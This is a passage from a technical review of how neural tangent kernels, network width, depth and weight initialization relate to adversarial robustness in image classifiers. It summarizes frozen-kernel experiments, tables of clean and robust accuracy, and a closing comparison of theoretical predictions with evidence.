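A robust network could owe its robustness to its kernel or to the way it combines the kernel's features. Loo and colleagues separated the two as follows:

1. Train ResNet-18 in the usual way for t epochs, on clean or attacked images, and record the weights θₜ.
2. Replace the network with its linear approximation in the weights around θₜ, which freezes the kernel. Also freeze the averages that the batch normalization layers use to rescale signals, since changing them would change the kernel.
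3. Remove the output that the network had already learned, leaving only Jₜ(x)·(θ − θₜ), where Jₜ(x) holds the derivatives at θₜ. This "centred" model starts from zero, so it can use the earlier training only through the kernel.
4. Train the centred model for another 100 epochs on clean or attacked images.
5. Attack the result with PGD and measure its robust accuracy.

Each cell of the table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, averaged over three runs. For comparison, adversarial training without freezing reached 81.6 and 51.8 percent.

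| Frozen kernel | Second stage on clean images | Second stage on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 34.1%, 0.0% | 10.5%, 6.3% |
| After 100 epochs of standard training | 85.1%, 41.4% | 84.9%, 76.2% |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7%, 55.5% | 81.2%, 57.5% |

The centred model reached 55.5 percent robust accuracy with the adversarially trained kernel, even though the second stage of training used no attacked images. With the initial kernel, it had no robustness after training on clean images and learned almost nothing from attacked ones.

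The initial kernel's score of zero is the most reliable figure in the table, because a weak attack can only overstate robustness. It is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem that networks close to their random initialization remain vulnerable. But the result does not extend to every tangent kernel at initialization, since Fu and Wang's Adv-NTK got some robustness from infinite-width kernels, even at the larger attack size of 8/255.

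Loo and colleagues found the same pattern at 8/255. The centred model with the adversarial kernel had 49.2 percent robust accuracy, compared with 35.8 percent for ordinary adversarial training. Clean training in the second stage with the kernel from standard training gave 32.3 percent.

### Why a network can be fragile when its final kernel is not

The 41.4 percent for the kernel from standard training is surprising, because the network that produced this kernel had almost no robust accuracy itself. The explanation that Loo and colleagues give starts from the fact that a network's output accumulates over training. For one output and very small steps, it is

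f_T(x) = f₀(x) − ∫ Σ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ(t) dt,

where Kₜ is the kernel at time t, gᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at xᵢ, and the integral runs from 0 to T. The derivatives gᵢ are large early in training and small once the network fits its labels. Most of the final function therefore comes from early kernels, which are less robust.

Their measurements support this. When they linearized the network without removing its existing output, training after epoch 30 added very little to that output, and the linearized model stayed almost as fragile as the original network. The model has to fit the labels again with the later kernel only when the existing output is removed, which is called centring.

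They also found that perturbations computed from the initial kernel did not transfer at all to fully trained networks. Tsilivis and Kempe had found that kernel perturbations do fool two-layer networks trained lazily, so such attacks appear to lose their effectiveness once the kernel has changed substantially.

### How far to trust the highest scores

Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD is untested against centred and linearized models. Some of their results suggest that it may have missed successful attacks.

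The 76.2 percent result is the main reason to doubt that robustness comes from the kernel. If it did, adversarial training should do better on the adversarial kernel than on the standard one, but it did almost 19 points worse. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they speculate that it helps to learn broad structure on clean images before adjusting to attacks, or that separating the two tasks makes adversarial training more stable.

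A comparison at epoch 10 of adversarial training raises the same question. All three second-stage models in the table started from the same network with its output subtracted, used frozen batch normalization, and were trained on clean images.

| Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Distance from the epoch-10 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen kernel | 81.7% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.0001 | 82.1% | 45.0% | 0.014 |
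| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.01 | 82.2% | 44.4% | 0.029 |

Loo and colleagues conclude that the kernel must stay frozen to keep its full robustness. A distance of 0.014 corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees, which is a small change for a loss of 17 points. That change could still explain the loss, since clean training may damage exactly the features that resist attack. But the same gap would appear if PGD worked less well on the frozen model. Testing the frozen model on perturbations computed on the ordinary networks would help separate the two explanations, as transferred attacks did for Robust Feature Inference.

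The claim that a frozen kernel beats ordinary adversarial training depends on how strong PGD is, but the initial kernel's failure and the kernel's change during training do not.

### The kernel settles earlier and relies more on its top eigenvectors

Tsilivis and Kempe made similar measurements on smaller convolutional networks, with three layers before the output layer for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. They trained for 200 epochs at a fixed learning rate, with 20-step PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They tracked the kernel on one batch of a few hundred images.

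The tangent kernel rotated quickly at first under both standard and adversarial training. It rotated further under adversarial training, but stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under standard training, it kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger.

Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should count two images as similar less readily, which would keep the kernel's entries small. The size of the weights could also explain the difference. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network of depth L by c multiplies its kernel by c^(2L−2). Doubling the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, which has seven layers of weights, makes its kernel 4,096 times as large without changing any classification. The kernel's direction and the distribution of its eigenvalues are better evidence because neither depends on this scale.

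On CIFAR-10, the kernel's top 20 eigenvalues gained a larger share of Σλᵢ² under adversarial training than under standard training, and kept it. The top eigenvectors also rotated substantially. In a fixed kernel, the features with the largest eigenvalues tend to be the robust ones, so Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and gives them more weight. This conclusion assumes that the same pattern holds in the new kernel, because they did not measure the robustness of each feature there.

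Kernel B has both this concentration and the higher effective rank that Loo and colleagues found. The two are compatible because a few dominant directions can coexist with a long, even tail.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tested whether adversarial training still works once the kernel is fixed. They linearized the CIFAR-10 network at the start, after 25 epochs and after 50 epochs, and continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with training the full network, whose kernel could still change. The earlier they linearized, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

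### A longer training run and newer evidence

The closest replication is *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* by Li, Li and colleagues (2023). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with attacks of up to 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, then hardly changed until epoch 100. When the learning rate fell, the kernel changed sharply again and kept changing until the end of training. The stable period that the two 2022 studies observed may therefore depend partly on the learning rate, and a kernel frozen at epoch 50 would not reflect the later change.

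Li and colleagues disagree with Loo and colleagues on two points. They found that the robust network's effective rank was higher only before the learning rate fell, after which PGD and standard training gave similar values. They also report that different training methods produced the same kernel early on, and that the kernels diverged only after epoch 100. However, kernels computed on attacked images did differ between methods, so the second disagreement may depend on the images used to compute the kernel.

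If early training builds much the same kernel with or without attacks, adversarial training can start later. Li and colleagues trained on clean images for the first 100 of 200 epochs and on attacked images for the rest. This cut the training time from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds with little change in clean or robust accuracy. The result also agrees with the run in which Loo and colleagues switched to attacked images halfway through training and the kernel moved to its adversarial form.

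Newer papers address parts of the problem but don't repeat the frozen-kernel experiment. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that larger learning rates align the final kernel's leading eigenvectors more closely with the labels, even without adversarial training, so comparisons between standard and adversarial kernels need to use the same learning rate. *Adversarial LassoNet* shows that perturbations raise the kernel's effective rank when they add proportionally more to its weak directions than to its dominant ones. This result covers only very small perturbations, and the paper's networks are designed to select a few input variables, unlike the convolutional and residual networks in the other studies.

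In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested fixed kernels with stronger attacks, including AutoAttack and a method that does not use gradients. They used Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, which depend on the distance between images and do not come from a network. These models were consistently more robust than networks trained on clean images. In a test on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, one of the kernel models was harder to fool on the median image than an adversarially trained fully connected network. They also let a kernel adapt to the data by repeatedly reweighting the input directions using the model's gradients. The adapted kernels kept nearly all of their robustness, but further rounds could reduce it. A kernel can therefore be robust without learning features, which do not by themselves make it more robust.

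## How the predictions compare with adversarially trained networks in practice

Few experiments on adversarially trained networks measure exactly what a theorem describes. Most theorems bound a slope, while most experiments report robust accuracy, which also depends on how well the network classifies clean images. Tests of how initialization affects robustness are even rarer, and most use ordinary rather than adversarial training.

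### Width and the trade-off with clean accuracy

Wu and colleagues used WideResNet-34 to test their prediction that wider networks are more sensitive. This 34-layer residual network has a "widening factor" that multiplies the number of channels in every stage. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which penalizes output changes with strength λ, and attacked the test images with 20-step PGD, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. The stable share in the table is the share of images whose predicted class the attack could not change. Robust accuracy counts only images that are both stable and correctly classified.

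| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable share | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 82.8% | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| 10 | 15 | 82.8% | 70.9% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 21 | 79.3% | 74.2% | 55.3% |

With λ fixed at 6, the stable share falls as width grows, as predicted. The input gradients of the loss are also generally larger in wider networks throughout training. But wider networks reach higher clean accuracy at the same λ, so a fixed λ gives a different balance between accuracy and stability at each width. At a clean accuracy of 82.8 percent, networks with width factors 5 and 10 have almost the same stable share. The network with factor 5 and λ = 21 does better than the one with factor 1 and λ = 6 on all three measures. Width therefore improves the trade-off considerably up to factor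 5 and only slightly after that.

The small drop in robust accuracy from factor 5 to factor 10 at λ = 6 also depends on the attack. Under FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, the wider network scored 52.7 percent and the narrower one 52.1. When Wu and colleagues adjusted λ to the width and added unlabeled images, increasing the widening factor of a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.0 to 61.8 percent.

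Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with PGD training on CIFAR-10, again testing with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They kept the depth at 34 layers and multiplied the width of every stage by the same factor. An eightfold increase in width raised robust accuracy from 50.9 to 55.4 percent, with about 70 percent of the gain coming from the first doubling. The narrowest network had a much lower measured slope and a higher stable share, but its clean accuracy was too low for it to benefit.

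These results give little support to the prediction from random-features models that extra width can make adversarial training overfit. *Concave Certificates* (2026) tests overfitting more directly, by adversarially training a convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images. Across ten runs per setting, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth. A network can have a small gap and still have low robust accuracy, so this experiment does not show that larger networks are more robust.

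### Width after standard training

*NERO-Net* (2026) argues that studying only adversarially trained networks makes it difficult to assess how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. This matters here because several of the bounds describe networks that have not been adversarially trained.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, in fully connected networks of width 128 to 2,048 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With four layers, this distance grew with width on both datasets. With eight layers on MNIST, it fell at first. The narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99 percent training accuracy, while the widest needed two. When every network trained for seven epochs, the distance grew with width over the whole range.

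Zhu and colleagues also trained their networks equally long at every width, but their slope measure still worsened before it improved as width increased. The predicted initial harm from width may therefore occur for slopes but not for adversarial distances.

### Width and depth after full adversarial training

Kumano and colleagues tested whether their early-training predictions about width and depth still hold after full training. They trained fully connected residual networks for 200 epochs, using PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1. The table gives test accuracy under AutoAttack with the same per-pixel limit.

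| Width | MNIST, 5 layers | MNIST, 20 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 5 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.9% | 67.9% | 66.8% |

Width matters far more than depth in these networks. A network with five layers of 500 units has the same number of trainable weights as one with 20 layers of 250, but it reaches 79.2 percent on MNIST, while the deeper one reaches 48.1 percent.

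The experiment's design probably exaggerates the effect of width. Each network begins with a fixed random layer that converts the 784 pixels into one number per unit. At widths of 125, 250 and 500, this layer discards part of the information in the image, and training cannot change which part. The narrowest networks do little or no better than guessing. Some of the gain from width may therefore come from the first layer keeping more of the image.

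The weak effect of depth is consistent with a calculation for these residual networks. Their starting weights have variance 0.01 divided by the width, so each layer multiplies the mean squared input gradient by about 1.005. Twenty layers therefore increase the gradient's length by about 5 percent.

Depth matters more in networks without shortcuts. Kumano and colleagues trained plain and residual networks of many shapes on MNIST, again with attacks of up to 0.1. Deep, narrow plain networks failed to fit the attacked training images, as the theory predicts. Residual networks did not have this difficulty, and neither did plain networks under standard training.

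*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares convolutional networks with and without shortcuts at equal parameter counts. The narrower residual networks were usually more robust than the plain ones. The exceptions were at depths 3 and 4, where the residual networks reached zero training loss so early that they stopped changing before the stage of training that usually improved robustness most.

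### Where the layers are matters

In Huang and colleagues' bound, each extra layer multiplies the possible sensitivity. They tested the effect of depth by independently varying the number of residual blocks in the three stages of WideResNet-34-10. Each stage had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, which gave 125 networks. They kept the widening factor at 10 and used the same dataset, training and attack as in their width experiment.

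Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, but removing them from the last stage raised it. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and reached about 54 percent robust accuracy. The standard design, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The best network has 38 layers, more than the standard one, but half as many parameters.

Depth and parameter count change together in this experiment. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so a block in the last stage has about 16 times as many weights as one in the first. The benefit of a short last stage could come from having fewer layers there, fewer weights, or both.

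The slope measurements also do not fit a simple product bound. The slope from the input to each block's output rose within a stage but fell at the transition to the next. Narrowing the second stage lowered the slope of the whole network without improving its stable share or robust accuracy.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports a larger comparison of networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. For the same amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. Kumano and colleagues found the opposite at equal parameter counts, but many of their narrow networks were too small to learn the task well. The best balance between width and depth seems to depend on whether the network is already wide enough to do so.

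*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) compares networks of five depths on a network-intrusion task. Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks, on average across three gradient-based methods and several perturbation sizes. This trend matches the direction of the bound for He initialization, but an average over such different conditions is a weak test of how fast sensitivity grows with depth.

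### Evidence on initialization is thin

The most controlled experiments on the scale of the starting weights use networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Ennadir and colleagues trained a two-layer graph network to sort scientific papers by topic, using the citation datasets Cora and CiteSeer. They changed only the starting weights, kept the architecture, learning rate and number of epochs fixed, and averaged ten runs per setting. The attacks, which included a version of PGD for graphs, altered between 10 and 40 percent of the links.

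Networks were more vulnerable when their starting weights had a larger variance. For some of the larger attacks, the loss of accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between variances. Scaling up uniform or orthogonal starting weights had a similar effect. The choice of starting weights also affected the robustness of two defended graph networks, clearly on CiteSeer and a third dataset but only slightly on Cora.

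Ennadir and colleagues also compared four initialization schemes for one MNIST network. Clean accuracy was similar, but accuracy under PGD attacks of size 0.1 differed by about 60 points between the best and worst schemes. The schemes differ in the distribution of the weights as well as their scale, so the gap cannot be attributed to scale alone.

None of these networks was adversarially trained. Yadav and colleagues varied the random seed of fully connected networks, which leaves the initialization scale unchanged, and found only minor changes in clean and adversarial accuracy. This fits the theory, because their networks were shallow enough for gradient sizes to vary little between random initializations.

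Few experiments on adversarially trained image classifiers vary only the scale of the starting weights, and there is even less evidence for language models. A direct test would multiply one network's starting weights by several different factors, adversarially train each version to the same loss, and compare their adversarial distances.

### Which assumptions fail, and in which direction

**Normalization layers** change the effect of the initial weight scale. Batch normalization rescales each unit's input to a standard size, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c doesn't change the output. The loss gradient with respect to those weights shrinks by a factor of c, so the relative change in the weights from one training step shrinks by a factor of c². Larger initial weights therefore act like a smaller learning rate and keep these layers closer to lazy training. The large differences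 in gradient size that the theory predicts between He and LeCun initialization mostly disappear. Adversarial distance could increase or decrease as a result.

The theory predicts less harm from depth when a network has shortcut connections, so results for plain networks overstate the harm in deep residual networks, at least when it comes to whether adversarial training can get started.

Cross-entropy loss with all-or-nothing labels pushes networks out of the lazy regime. Label smoothing, which meets one of the conditions of Plenk and colleagues, can keep them in it. If the correct class has a target probability of 0.91 and each of nine others has 0.01, the network fits the target exactly when the correct output exceeds each of the others by ln 91 ≈ 4.5. An all-or-nothing label requires an infinite gap. Ordinary weight decay does not meet their other condition, because it pulls the weights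 towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

Plenk and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed training inputs, so it does not cover adversarial training. If a network cannot fit all the attacked images, large outputs increase the loss on the ones it misclassifies. Adversarial training may therefore limit how large the outputs grow, but this does not guarantee that training stays lazy.

Large learning rates also tend to move the weights further from their start. Wu and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, while Kumano and colleagues tested their capacity formula at 0.0001 for 500 steps. Time in that formula is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so the test covered only t = 0.05. The guarantee that networks are fragile near their random start no longer applies once training leaves the lazy regime, but the features the network then learns can be fragile too.

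Moderate width has two opposing effects on robustness. Kumano and colleagues found that attacks on random networks sometimes changed the output by more than their infinite-width bound. For Euclidean perturbations, the discrepancy shrank as the networks widened, so the limit can understate how sensitive a narrow network is. But weights in narrower networks also move further relative to their starting size, so adversarial training can remove more of the fragility present at initialization.

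Predictions based on the random initialization become less accurate over long training. Kumano and colleagues tracked their bounds during standard training of a three-layer MNIST network with 10,000 units per layer. The bound remained broadly accurate for one of four combinations of input and output norms, but the gap between bound and measurement widened for the other three.

Long adversarial training can also reduce robustness. The widest network in Huang and colleagues' scaling experiment peaked at 55.4 percent robust accuracy during training but fell to 51.1 percent by the end. Wu and colleagues traced such declines mainly to a falling stable share. With 500,000 extra images and a different training method, the same architecture finished at 66.5 percent, almost exactly its best value. This suggests that long training reduces robustness most when data is limited, as the theory of fitting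 noisy labels would predict, although the change of method may also have helped.

### Predictions and evidence

The table compares each prediction with the closest available test.

| Prediction | Regime | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity grows with width | Close to the random start | **Mixed.** Slopes rise and the stable share falls at fixed λ, but not at equal clean accuracy |
| Sensitivity rises with width, then falls | Lazy, standard training | **Mixed.** Slopes on MNIST agree; distances to the boundary do not. No close test under adversarial training |
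| Robust fitting requires large networks | Any training method | **Agrees in direction.** Robust accuracy rises with width, then levels off |
| Extra width increases adversarial risk | Random features, linear target | **Disagrees** for image networks with well-chosen λ |
| Width preserves capacity during adversarial training | Early training, very wide networks | **Agrees in direction** after full training, but the fixed first layer may explain part of the gain |
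| Depth increases sensitivity under He initialization | Lazy, standard training | **Mixed.** Slopes on MNIST agree; in adversarially trained residual networks, the effect depends on the stage |
| Depth reduces sensitivity under LeCun initialization | Lazy, standard training | **Agrees** for slopes on MNIST. **Missing** for adversarial distance |
| Deep, narrow networks without shortcuts resist adversarial training | Early adversarial training | **Agrees** on MNIST |
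| Larger starting weights reduce robustness | Bounds for standard training | **Agrees** for graph networks. **Missing** for adversarially trained image and language models |
| Networks near their random start stay fragile | Lazy, including adversarial training | **Agrees** for small MNIST networks and for a residual network with its initial kernel frozen |
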